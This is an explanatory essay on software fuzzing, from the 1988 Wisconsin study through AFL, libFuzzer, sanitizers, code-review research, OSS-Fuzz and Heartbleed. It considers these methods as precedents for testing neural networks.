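# Software fuzzing and automated testing as precedents for finding failures in neural networks

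## What are a bug, a test and a code path, and which of them does a neural network have?

Fuzzing tests software by automatically generating large numbers of inputs, many of them nonsense, and running a program on each one to see whether it fails. An input is anything a program reads, such as a file, a typed line or a message from another computer. The name comes from a 1988 student project, and programmers have used the method for more than three decades. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to apply it to neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots.

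That autumn Barton Miller, who taught operating systems at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. His modem had no error correction, according to UW-Madison's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), so the storm added stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed programs, including text editors and other standard tools. He offered the puzzle to his graduate class as a project. Three teams tried it, and one, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So, succeeded.

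*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes the team's program fuzz, which produces a stream of random characters, and another program that passes such a stream to interactive programs as though someone were typing it. The team tested 88 utilities, the standard programs that come with the UNIX operating system, on six versions of UNIX, though not every version had every utility. They used twelve kinds of stream, with or without unprintable characters, with or without the zero byte, and in three lengths, from 1,000 to 100,000 characters for most programs. The failure rate ranged from 12 of 49 utilities on IBM's AIX (24.5%) to 25 of 75 on Hewlett-Packard machines (33.3%). The AIX figure is more informative because that version had already been through commercial product testing.

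A fault, or bug, is a defect in a program that can cause wrong behaviour, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that appears when some input triggers the fault. A program can contain a fault for years without failing if it never receives such an input. Miller and colleagues counted two kinds of failure: crashes, in which the program stops abnormally, and hangs, in which it runs endlessly and no longer responds. Testers call whatever decides whether a test result is right or wrong an oracle. This study used about the simplest oracle possible, under which a program passed if it neither crashed nor hung. UW-Madison acknowledges that a Java compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would also pass.

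The team traced the crashes to their causes where they had the source code. One of the most common causes was copying input into an array, a fixed-length row of memory cells, without checking for the end of the array. The network programs ftp and telnet crashed because they read input through a library routine called gets, which gives the programmer no way to specify how much room there is. The Internet worm of 1988 had got into machines through the same routine. The units program detected arithmetic errors, but its error handler only added one to a count and returned to the same calculation, so the error recurred forever.

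The oddest case was in csh, the program in which many users typed their commands. The random input contained the string `!o%8f`, which tells csh to repeat the last command beginning with "o%8f". There was no such command, so csh put the string into an error message and passed it to a printing routine. That routine treats a percent sign as the start of a formatting instruction, so it tried to print a number that csh had not supplied, and on one system csh crashed.

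Weinberg (2017), in *fuzz testing and fuzz history*, recalls that programmers in the 1950s were already running their programs on punched cards taken from the trash. The Wisconsin study added public tools, a diagnosis of the crashes and failure counts across many programs. Some of the same bugs remained when the group looked again in 1995, according to UW-Madison's *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025). Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the experiment with the same simple method and found that 12% of the utilities failed on Linux, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

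Programmers also look for faults through code review, in which someone other than the author reads the code and judges whether it is right. A reviewer can notice a wrong answer that causes no crash, which the Wisconsin oracle could not. But the reviewer has to imagine the input that breaks the code, and some inputs are hard to imagine. The bibliography program bibtex contained the loop `while (*s != ' ') s++;`, which moves along the text until it reaches a space. This works on an ordinary bibliography, so a reviewer who pictures one will approve it, but the loop runs off the end of the text if the text has no space in it. To catch the csh fault, a reviewer would have had to consider two distant parts of the program together, each reasonable on its own.

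Sometimes programmers could imagine the input that would break a program but dismissed it. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of UNIX, once fed a line of 2,000 characters to every program in a main system directory, and many crashed. *Has this been discussed on-list* (McVoy, 2022) quotes Doug McIlroy, Ritchie's colleague at Bell Labs, who recalled that nobody was surprised and nobody fixed the programs. McIlroy attributed such code to the attitude that "no real-life input looks like that".

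### Paths through a program

A code path is the sequence of instructions that a program runs on one input. The function below splits a restaurant bill between Ann and Bob, either of whom may have left early.

```
def share(bill, ann_left, bob_left):
    people = 2
    if ann_left: people = people - 1
    if bob_left: people = people - 1
    return bill / people
```

Each if-statement has two branches, one for yes and one for no, which makes four branches. A path takes one branch at each if-statement, so there are two times two, or four, paths. For a bill of 60, the four paths give the following results.

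| Ann left? | Bob left? | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 2 | 30 |
| yes | no | 1 | 60 |
| no | yes | 1 | 60 |
| yes | yes | 0 | crash (division by zero) |

The fault is the missing check for an empty table, and the failure is the crash in the last row. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, branches or similar units that a set of tests has run. If a tester tries only the two middle rows, both tests give the right answer, and together they run every line and take all four branches. Code coverage is then 100%, even though neither test took the path that crashes.

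The number of paths through a program doubles with each additional if-statement in a row. Thirty if-statements give more than a billion paths, and a loop can make the number unlimited, so testers settle for counting the lines or branches their tests run. This count is crude but useful, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. Modern fuzzers also use it to guide their search, keeping the inputs that reach new code.

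### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network is a program too, but people write only a small part of it. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common choice, called ReLU, turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one alone. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, such a neuron outputs

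a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The number a is the neuron's activation for that input. Many networks also add a constant to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last produces a score for each category.

A training algorithm sets a neural network's weights, which start out random. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then it repeats the process with another example. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with ordinary software, whose developers specify its logic directly. A network's developers can influence what it learns only indirectly, by changing the training data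 or the network's layout.

A language model is a neural network whose input is text, cut into words or smaller pieces called tokens, and whose output is a probability for every token that could come next. A short loop writes a reply by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) fits a complete language model, including its training, into about 200 lines of Python. The model learns from some 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "karia". It has 4,192 weights, while large modern models have hundreds of billions. Karpathy writes that ChatGPT is the same core loop scaled up enormously, with further training to make it conversational.

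### One input runs nearly all the code

Karpathy's *microgpt.py* (2026) is small enough to count its branches by hand. The function that turns a token into predictions contains no if-statement. The loop that generates names contains one, which ends the loop when the model outputs the end-of-name marker. "Emma" and "olivia" therefore go through the same lines, with a few more repetitions for the longer name. ReLU chooses between zero and its input, but it does so arithmetically, as max(0, x), and the same instructions follow in either case.

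Pei and colleagues measured code coverage in 15 networks, which between them classified handwritten digits and photographs, steered cars, and detected malicious PDF files and Android apps. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in each network, and for most of the networks one input was enough. By this ordinary measure, testing was therefore complete after ten inputs at most.

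They counted lines of Python, however, and that Python calls large matrix-arithmetic libraries, which contain many if-statements of their own. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) considers those as well. Many of the branches in such libraries depend on the size of the matrices, which the layout of the network fixes in advance. The values inside the matrices, which differ between a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, mostly don't affect which branch runs. An ordinary fuzzer that looks for inputs that run new code might therefore find nothing of interest in a network, however varied the network's behaviour.

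Engineers who run language models use this sameness to gain speed. A CUDA graph records the operations sent to the graphics chip that does the arithmetic, so the chip can replay them without the main processor rerunning the program. According to NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, such a recording holds a single execution path. If the condition in an if-statement later changes, the replay still follows the branch taken during recording. Language models mostly tolerate this restriction, which would make most other software useless.

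The tolerance has limits. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* describes how vLLM, a server program, chooses between ways of running the model, with or without a full recording, depending on the mix of requests it is handling. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes how another server, SGLang, leaves breaks in its recordings for parts that a CUDA graph cannot hold. Many recent models also have "mixture-of-experts" layers, in which a small component selects the blocks of weights that will process each token, so different inputs use different parts of the network. The selection determines which numbers enter the multiplication, but the code that multiplies them is largely the same for all the blocks.

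### Where the fault can be

A deployed network runs inside ordinary software that loads files, splits text into tokens, does the arithmetic and returns the answer, and this software has ordinary bugs. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately introduced one when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, using a poor implementation of the formula that measures the network's error. The network reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the standard collection of digits triggered the bug, but their fuzzer soon found images that did. For those images the calculation returned "not a number", the value a computer gives when a calculation has no defined result. A programmer can fix this bug by rewriting the formula. A stale CUDA graph is worse because it can produce wrong results without a crash, but it too has a cause that someone can find in the code and correct.

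The learned function can also fail while all of that software works as intended. Pei and colleagues tested a steering network that correctly steered left when shown a picture of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version. Both pictures went through the same kind of calculation, and no line of the program was wrong. If there is a fault, it is in the weights, probably spread over a great many of them, and a reviewer who inspected them would see only numbers. The Wisconsin oracle would not detect the failure either, because the network neither crashed nor hung, but returned a steering angle as it does for every picture. The same is true of a language model that states a falsehood in good English. Karpathy treats such statements and "karia" alike, as plausible continuations that happen not to be real.

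A neural network thus has inputs and failures like any other program, but its faults may have no specific location, and it has hardly any separate code paths. Because one test already runs nearly all the code, a tester must count something else to find out which of the network's behaviours remain untried. The tester also needs an oracle that can tell wrong answers from right ones, even though both arrive in the same form.

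## How does a coverage-guided fuzzer work?

A coverage-guided fuzzer directs its search using the separate branches in ordinary software, which neural networks lack. Unlike the Wisconsin tool, it keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more.

Michal Zalewski's AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is one of the most widely used coverage-guided fuzzers. After its development had stalled for 18 months, volunteers began collecting improvements in a successor, AFL++, described in *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020). A third fuzzer, libFuzzer, comes with the LLVM compiler. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer*, its original authors now work on another fuzzer, Centipede, but important bugs in libFuzzer are still fixed. AFL, AFL++ and libFuzzer differ in many details but share the same basic loop.

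### The loop

The tester first compiles the program with instrumentation, which is extra instructions that record where execution goes. The tester also supplies starting inputs, called seeds, which for an image viewer might be a few small image files. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2017) describes the steps that follow.

1. Choose a seed from the queue.
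2. Decide how many new inputs to make from it.
3. Make one by mutating, or slightly changing, a copy of the seed.
4. Run the instrumented program on the new input.
5. If the program crashes, save the input for a programmer to examine. If it doesn't crash but reaches new code, add the input to the queue as a seed. Otherwise throw it away.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the planned number is used up, then go back to step 1.

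The loop runs until the tester stops it or a time limit expires.

AFL's mutations are crude and don't depend on what the input means. It starts with systematic changes, such as flipping single bits, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause errors, like zero or the largest number that fits in an integer. Later it stacks random changes, copies and deletes blocks of data, and splices two seeds together. AFL has still produced valid JPEG images from an almost empty file, because the loop kept each change that happened to bring the file closer to one.

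### Edges, hit counts and buckets

An edge is a jump from one straight-line block of code to the next. AFL++, libFuzzer and a third popular fuzzer, honggfuzz, all track edges by default, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. AFL counts them in an edge map, a table of 65,536 one-byte counters. The compiler gives every block a random number, and on entering a block the program runs three added steps, described in AFL++'s *Technical Details*:

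```
index = current XOR previous
map[index] = map[index] + 1
previous = current, shifted right by one bit
```

XOR compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. Suppose block A has the number 12 (1100 in binary) and block B has 7 (0111). When the program jumps from A to B, the shift has turned 12 into 6 (0110), and 7 XOR 6 is 1, so counter 1 goes up. When it jumps from B to A, the shift has turned 7 into 3 (0011), and 12 XOR 3 is 15, so counter 15 goes up. Without the shift, both jumps would add to counter 11, and the fuzzer could not tell them apart.

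Tracking edges gives more information than tracking blocks. The paths A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same five blocks, but the second contains three edges that the first lacks. The fuzzer does not compare whole paths, because loops can create an unlimited number of them. Once it has run A-B-C-D-E and A-B-C-A-E, it has already recorded every edge in the longer path A-B-C-A-B-C-A-B-C-D-E.

But that longer path takes the edge from A to B three times, and AFL also tracks how often an input takes each edge. It sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. An input counts as new if the count for any edge falls in a bucket not seen before for that edge. Running a loop twice instead of once is therefore new, but running it 48 times instead of 47 is not. Without the buckets, a single long loop could fill the queue with nearly identical inputs. AFL++ still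 uses the same buckets, as its documentation page *MapDensity.md* explains. AFL keeps most inputs because of their hit counts, and only 10 to 30% of a typical queue was added for reaching a new edge.

Two edges can share a counter in the map, so the fuzzer may overlook a new edge if it has already seen the other one. According to AFL++, 7% of edges collide in a program with 10,000 branches, and 30% in one with 50,000. Newer versions can avoid collisions by assigning edge numbers after the whole program has been assembled. In a sample build, AFL++ instrumented 12,071 locations without a collision, where the older method would have averaged 1,046 collisions. The one-byte counters also return to zero after 255, so an edge that an input takes exactly 256 times appears not to have been taken. Fioraldi and colleagues tested two fixes. Making the counter skip zero improved both coverage and speed,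 but freezing it at 255 made the fuzzer worse overall.

AFL's technical notes include a test of how much each kind of guidance helps. The test fuzzed GNU patch, which applies a list of changes to a text file, and the only seed was a dummy text file that reached 163 edges.

| Guidance | Edges reached | Furthest input produced |
|---|---|---|
| none | 265 | first four bytes of a valid list |
| blocks | 1,130 | almost valid list |
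| edges | 2,070 | valid list with one section of changes |
| edges and hit counts | 2,597 | valid list with four sections |

The fuzzer's own developer ran this test on only one program, but the differences are large. They were smaller in a second trial that began with a valid list and used only simple mutations, where AFL reached 2,040 edges and blind fuzzing reached 1,409, partly because the valid list already exercised some of the program's code.

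### Guessing "FUZZ"

A small example shows where the advantage comes from. The program below reads four bytes and crashes if they spell "FUZZ".

```
if s[0] == 'F':
    if s[1] == 'U':
        if s[2] == 'Z':
            if s[3] == 'Z':
                crash()
```

A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, four-byte inputs. A fuzzer that guesses at random needs that many tries on average to find a particular one, which takes about 50 days at 1,000 runs a second.

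Now suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from the seed "aaaa", and each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte of the newest seed to a random value. A mutation has a 1/4 chance of picking the first byte and a 1/256 chance of setting it to "F", so it produces "Faaa" with probability 1/1,024. This input passes the first check and reaches a new edge, so the fuzzer keeps it. The chance of getting from "Faaa" to "FUaa" is again 1/1,024. Some mutations will replace the "F", but each wastes only one run because "Faaa" is still in the queue.

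If each try succeeds with probability p, the expected number of tries E follows from a short argument. The fuzzer always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it fails and is back where it started:

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p.

Each letter therefore takes 1,024 runs on average, and all four take 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 runs, or about four seconds. The guided fuzzer is faster because it finds the four bytes one after another, so their waiting times add up, whereas the blind fuzzer has to get all four right in the same run, so their probabilities multiply.

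LLVM's documentation includes a log of a run on a similar program, which crashes on "HI!". Starting without a seed, libFuzzer reached new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and crashed the program soon after run 1,832. Blind guessing among three-byte inputs would need about 16.8 million runs. Besides tracking edges, libFuzzer had help from the values that the program compares, which it examines by default.

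### Dividing effort among seeds

The figure of 4,096 assumes that the fuzzer works only on its newest seed and moves on as soon as it finds a better one. A real queue usually holds between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, most of which produce nothing interesting when mutated. A power schedule is the rule that decides how many inputs to make from each seed, and this number is called the seed's energy.

AFL gives a seed roughly the same energy each time its turn comes, often about 80,000 inputs, which take around a minute to run. Böhme and colleagues calculated the effect of a fixed energy on a puzzle identical to the "FUZZ" one except for the word. With 65,536 inputs per seed, the fuzzer needs some 262,000 runs to find the crash. This takes only about four minutes, but it is 64 times as many runs as necessary.

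They also measured how unevenly AFL's inputs are distributed across paths. After AFL had run for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the names in a compiled program, 30% of the paths it had found had received only one input each, while another 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000 each. Many inputs go to the paths that reject invalid files, because random changes usually break a valid file and seldom repair an invalid one.

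Ideally a seed would get 1/p inputs, where p is the chance that a mutation of it reaches something new, but nobody knows p beforehand. Böhme and colleagues therefore start low and double the energy each time the seed comes up again. One of their schedules, which they call cut-off exponential, gives seed i the energy

energy(i) = min((α(i)/β) · 2^s(i), M) if f(i) ≤ μ, and 0 otherwise.

Here s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the seed, f(i) is the number of inputs so far that followed the same path, and μ is the average of f over all known paths. α(i) is the energy AFL would assign to the seed, the constant β scales it down, and M is an upper limit. A seed gets no energy while its path has been followed more often than average. In the "FUZZ" puzzle, this rule brings the expected number of runs back to about 4,000. A gentler version reduces the energy of seeds on frequently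 followed paths in proportion to f(i) instead of cutting it off.

Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, found three vulnerabilities in a set of standard programming tools that AFL missed in eight 24-hour runs, and found six others about seven times faster than AFL. They don't describe AFLFast as able to find anything AFL could not, because both use the same mutations and AFL should find the same vulnerabilities given enough time. AFL++ later adopted AFLFast's schedules and added others. Fioraldi and colleagues warn that techniques that speed up fuzzing on some programs slow it down on others, so a tester may have to try several.

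### One comparison instead of four

A schedule cannot help if the program gives no sign that an input is getting closer. Many programs read four bytes as a single 32-bit number and check it in one step:

```
if word == 0x46555A5A:    # the bytes F, U, Z, Z
    crash()
```

Now "Faaa", "FUaa" and "FUZa" all take the same edge as "aaaa", so the fuzzer discards them. A fuzzer that changes one byte at a time can therefore never get from "aaaa" to "FUZZ". It would have to change all four bytes correctly in one mutation, at odds of about one in 4.3 billion, so finding "FUZZ" would again take about 50 days. Such checks are common because files in many formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies the format.

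*Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (laf-intel, 2016) presented a remedy called comparison splitting. The compiler rewrites the comparison as four nested comparisons of one byte each. Each correct byte then reaches a new edge again, and the expected number of runs drops back to 4,096. In *Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU*, Fioraldi (2019) achieved nearly the same effect for programs whose source code is unavailable, by recording how many bytes match whenever the program compares two numbers.

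The proposal prompted Konstantin Serebryany, who worked on libFuzzer, to try a variant. His version leaves the comparison unchanged but counts how many bits differ between the two numbers, and treats a count not yet seen at that comparison as new coverage. In the same discussion, he reported a striking result on the code for woff2, a format for fonts on web pages. libFuzzer was stuck at 24 edges after two million runs without the extra signal, but reached 173 edges after 1.1 million runs with it. The runs with the signal were far slower, at about 5,400 a second compared with 190,000 without it.

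Zalewski got weaker results when he tried a similar technique on two image-reading programs. It slowed AFL by about 15%, and the gains were just enough to make up for that. According to LLVM, Serebryany's method can halve the speed and make the queue several times larger. AFL++ leaves comparison splitting off by default, according to its *README.laf-intel.md*.

AFL++ also offers a shortcut, adapted from the fuzzer RedQueen. It records both sides of each comparison, and if one side appears in the input, it replaces that part of the input with the other side. For example, when the program compares "aaaa" with "FUZZ", the fuzzer replaces "aaaa" in the input with "FUZZ". This works only if the program compares the input bytes as they are. LLVM's *ThreeBytes.cpp*, a test puzzle for libFuzzer, first combines three letters into one sum (the first letter, plus 251 times the second, plus 251² times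 the third) and compares the result with the sum for "FUZ". The fuzzer can see the required sum, but copying it into the input does not produce the letters.

Checksums cause similar trouble. A checksum is a number calculated from a file's data so that a program can detect damage, and almost any mutation makes it wrong. A PNG image has one for every section. The LLVM project advises testers to build a version of the program with these checks turned off.

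### Sanitizers

The "FUZZ" program crashes as soon as it goes wrong, but many memory errors do not cause an immediate crash. A C program that writes one byte past the end of an array may only change a neighbouring variable and keep running. Because libFuzzer runs many inputs in one process, the damage may cause a crash only during a later, harmless input, which leaves the tester studying the wrong input.

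Sanitizers solve this with checks, added by the compiler, that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) presented the best-known one in *AddressSanitizer*. The tool keeps one "shadow" byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory, recording whether the program may use them. It surrounds each array or other object with forbidden strips called redzones, and quarantines freed memory for a while before reusing it. Before each memory access, the added code checks the shadow byte. If the access is forbidden, it stops the program and prints where the error happened.

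*MallocSan* (2026) reports that the protection causes an average slowdown of 73% and uses about 3.4 times the memory. For a fuzzer, the protection is worth this overhead. Related sanitizers detect the use of uninitialized memory, arithmetic overflows, and data races between threads.

False alarms are rare by design. Google's sanitizer team lists "zero tolerance for false positives" among its main principles, though LLVM warns that an optional check on containers, such as lists that grow as needed, is prone to them. AddressSanitizer also stops at the first error it finds. LLVM's *Clang 3.3 documentation* explains that users of an older tool, Valgrind, often dismissed its correct warnings as mistakes, but they cannot ignore a program that halts. AddressSanitizer can miss an error if a bad memory access skips over a redzone and lands inside another valid object. Like the Wisconsin oracle, it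 also cannot detect when a program gives a wrong answer.

### What the method depends on

Coverage-guided fuzzing works because each run takes little compute, partial progress is visible and failures are unmistakable. If any one of these conditions were missing, the calculation in the "FUZZ" example would change.

Fuzzer developers work hard on speed because 4,096 runs would take almost three days if each run took a minute instead of a millisecond. AFL starts the program once and then clones the waiting copy for each input, which speeds up fast programs by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Feeding many inputs to a single copy can give a speedup of five times or more. By default, AFL stops any run that lasts more than about five times as long as normal, even if it might have reached new code. GitHub gives typical limits of 1 to 10 milliseconds per run.

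Speed also makes up for the crudeness of the mutations. A more careful method, symbolic execution, solves the program's conditions to construct an input for a chosen path, so it wastes few tests but spends much longer on each. Böhme and colleagues compared AFLFast, a fuzzer that does no such analysis, with KLEE, a well-known symbolic execution tool, on the programs from KLEE's original evaluation. KLEE was quicker to find six of the nine known errors, but AFLFast found five new bugs that KLEE did not. On average, AFLFast ran 82% of the lines of code and KLEE ran 78%.

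Whether coverage reveals progress depends on how the program is written, as the two versions of the "FUZZ" check show, and on whether the program does the same thing each time it gets the same input. The XML library libxml uses random numbers in one of its internal tables, so two runs on almost identical inputs can take different edges, and a fuzzer will fill its queue with inputs that reached new edges only by chance. The LLVM project advises testers to remove such randomness where they can. AFL runs each new seed several times to check whether it always takes the same edges.

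A fuzzer needs an unmistakable sign of failure because it completes far more runs than anyone could check. At 1,000 runs a second, it completes 86.4 million a day. An oracle that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce about 86 false alarms a day for someone to investigate. Crashes and sanitizer reports can be detected without a person checking each run, and the fuzzer saves the input so that a programmer can repeat the failure. Many crashing inputs may trigger the same fault, so AFL counts a crash as unique only if it takes an edge that no earlier crash took, or lacks one that all earlier crashes shared.

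## What did fuzzers find that code reviewers had missed?

Fuzzers have found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software, many of them in code that other programmers had already read and approved. This doesn't show that fuzzing is better than code review, because fuzzers mostly run on code that has already been reviewed.

### Experiments on reviewers

In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (faults an attacker can exploit). None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

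Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. At least three years of professional experience were reported for 105 of them. The researchers did not mention security at first. Each participant received one of two versions of the change, both of which failed to check user input properly. The version given to 80 people put the user's text directly into a database query, which let an attacker insert commands, a textbook vulnerability called SQL injection. The version given to the other 66 let employees buy extra vacation days and multiplied the number of days by a price. It accepted negative numbers, so an employee could enter minus five days and be paid for them.

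Of 80 reviewers, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) noticed the negative number. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and another 7 found the negative number. The other 45 of the 66 never found the negative number, although the code they were shown contained everything they needed to find it. The two faults have the same cause and a similar remedy, but reviewers had a well-known attack in mind for only one. People who often reviewed code did better in the first round, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

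Some participants explained that they had been checking whether the code worked and was well written, not whether someone could attack it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how much that matters by asking 150 developers to review code with two security faults: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. One group got no special instructions, and a second was asked to look for security problems. Two more groups got the same request and a checklist, one of which was tailored to the faults in the code. The request alone made reviewers about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability, and neither checklist improved the result significantly.

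### Reviews in real projects

Reviewers in an experiment have no stake in the code, so records of real reviews are a useful check. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) searched 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. They classified 6,146 comments by hand and found that reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. But memory errors and mismanaged resources accounted for only 4 to 9% of the concerns, compared with 17 to 29% of the projects' known vulnerabilities. Reviewers may overlook such faults, or the faults may be more likely than others to be listed as vulnerabilities once they get past review.

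Even when a reviewer raised a concern, developers tried to fix the code in only about 40% of cases. In 6 to 9% of cases, the project accepted the change while the discussion was still unresolved.

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 Chromium OS code reviews that caught a security fault with 374 that missed one. The kinds of fault that reviewers caught were very different from the kinds they missed.

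| Kind of fault | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| access outside a block of memory | 42 | 16 |
| failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

The researchers collected the two groups differently, so these figures are not catch rates. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "overflow", "race" and "strcpy" (the name of a dangerous function), which favours the faults those words describe. They took the missed faults from the project's bug tracker. The pattern still makes sense, because a reviewer can spot a dangerous function in a single line but may have to follow memory through several files to notice that a program uses it after releasing it. The number of directories a change touched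 was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers would miss the fault. Surprisingly, reviewers with more reviewing experience also missed more.

When the lines that cause a bug are far apart in the code, the distance hinders a fuzzer much less than a reviewer, because the fuzzer executes those lines in the same run. The csh crash in the Wisconsin study is an example.

### The record of OSS-Fuzz

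The largest record of what fuzzers find comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service for open-source projects that Google launched in 2016. A project's developers write a small function, called a fuzz target, that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the code they want to test. OSS-Fuzz then repeatedly rebuilds the project, fuzzes each new version with sanitizers on, and reports each new bug it finds, along with the input that triggers it.

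After five months, the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). Of these bugs, 264 were potential security vulnerabilities, including 33 in the office suite LibreOffice. By May 2025, the service had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to the project's page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*.

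Most of these bugs are mundane. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 reports filed between 2016 and 2020 from 316 projects. In 52% of them, the main harm was that the program crashed, hung or ran out of memory. Another 23% were signs of faulty logic, such as a number too large for its variable or a failed check that the programmers had written themselves. In 14%, the program read memory it should not have, which can leak secrets. Only 2% were writes past the end of a block of memory, which can let an attacker take over the program.

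Developers had not fixed 22% of the bugs when Ding and Le Goues collected their data. The main reason seems to be that some failures don't recur reliably when a developer reruns the same input. Such "flaky" bugs made up 13% of the total, and 86% of them were still unfixed, compared with 12% of the others.

Estimates of how long the bugs had existed differ widely. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work with a median of 5 days from introduction to detection in Ding and Le Goues's data, and a median lifespan of 324 days in another group's analysis of 44,102 reports and the code changes behind them. The different methods may explain part of the gap. A third group found that recent changes had introduced about 77% of the bugs. OSS-Fuzz therefore works largely as a check on new code, and often catches a fault soon after the change that introduced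 it.

Fuzzing has also found many bugs in old code. People had already extensively audited and fuzzed ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, two related image-handling libraries. Hanno Böck, an experienced tester, had remarked that the easy finds in ImageMagick were gone. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes how he and Paul Kehrer added ImageMagick to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and GraphicsMagick in February 2018. Fuzzing found security issues within hours of each addition, and eventually found more than 425 in total.

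These bugs are also evidence of what more extensive fuzzing can find, because earlier fuzzers had missed them too. Gaynor credits the computing power that Google supplied, which he estimates at about 30 processor cores per fuzz target. Each library had more than 100 decoders for different image formats, and OSS-Fuzz tested each one separately. It also used a sanitizer that detects the use of uninitialized memory, which most people left out because it requires recompiling every library the program uses.

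### Heartbleed

A person reading the code was the first to find Heartbleed, the best-known bug in OpenSSL, though it is often cited as a success for fuzzing. The bug was in how OpenSSL handled "heartbeat" messages, which one computer sends to another to check that the connection is still alive. The message contains some data and a number giving the data's length, and the receiver sends the data back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the data. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive whatever was next to them in the server's memory, possibly including its private encryption keys.

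According to Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, a German graduate student volunteering on OpenSSL introduced the Heartbleed bug in 2011, and a British consultant approved the change. The bug went unreported for more than two years, until two groups found it. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, writes that Neel Mehta and his team at Google found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Three engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it with the company's fuzzer on 2 April (Schneier gives 3 April).

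Codenomicon's developers had programmed their fuzzer with the rules of the protocol so that it could generate nearly correct messages (Openwall, 2015). It was not coverage-guided. They had also just added a feature called Safeguard, which checked the program's replies for signs of trouble. The engineers were working on this feature when they found the bug, according to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*.

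A program that reads too much memory usually doesn't crash, but AddressSanitizer, available since 2012, detects such reads. In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Böck (2015) combined it with AFL and rediscovered Heartbleed without giving the fuzzer any information specific to the bug. He reports in *Fix all the bugs* that this took about six hours, and that Konstantin Serebryany needed five minutes with libFuzzer. However, both men knew which program to test. Wheeler also notes that in early 2014 AFL was little known and did not yet work well with AddressSanitizer.

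So one reader found the fault in code that another had approved. A fuzzer with a better oracle also found it, after ordinary fuzzers had missed it.

### Reviewers go first

OSS-Fuzz's totals are biased against reviewers because they exclude the faults that reviewers caught before the code was accepted. Suppose a project's programmers introduce 100 faults, reviewers catch 60, and a fuzzer later finds 20 of the remaining 40. The bug tracker will list the fuzzer's 20 faults but none of the reviewers' 60. Nobody knows how many of the 516 faults caught in the Chromium OS reviews a fuzzer would also have found.

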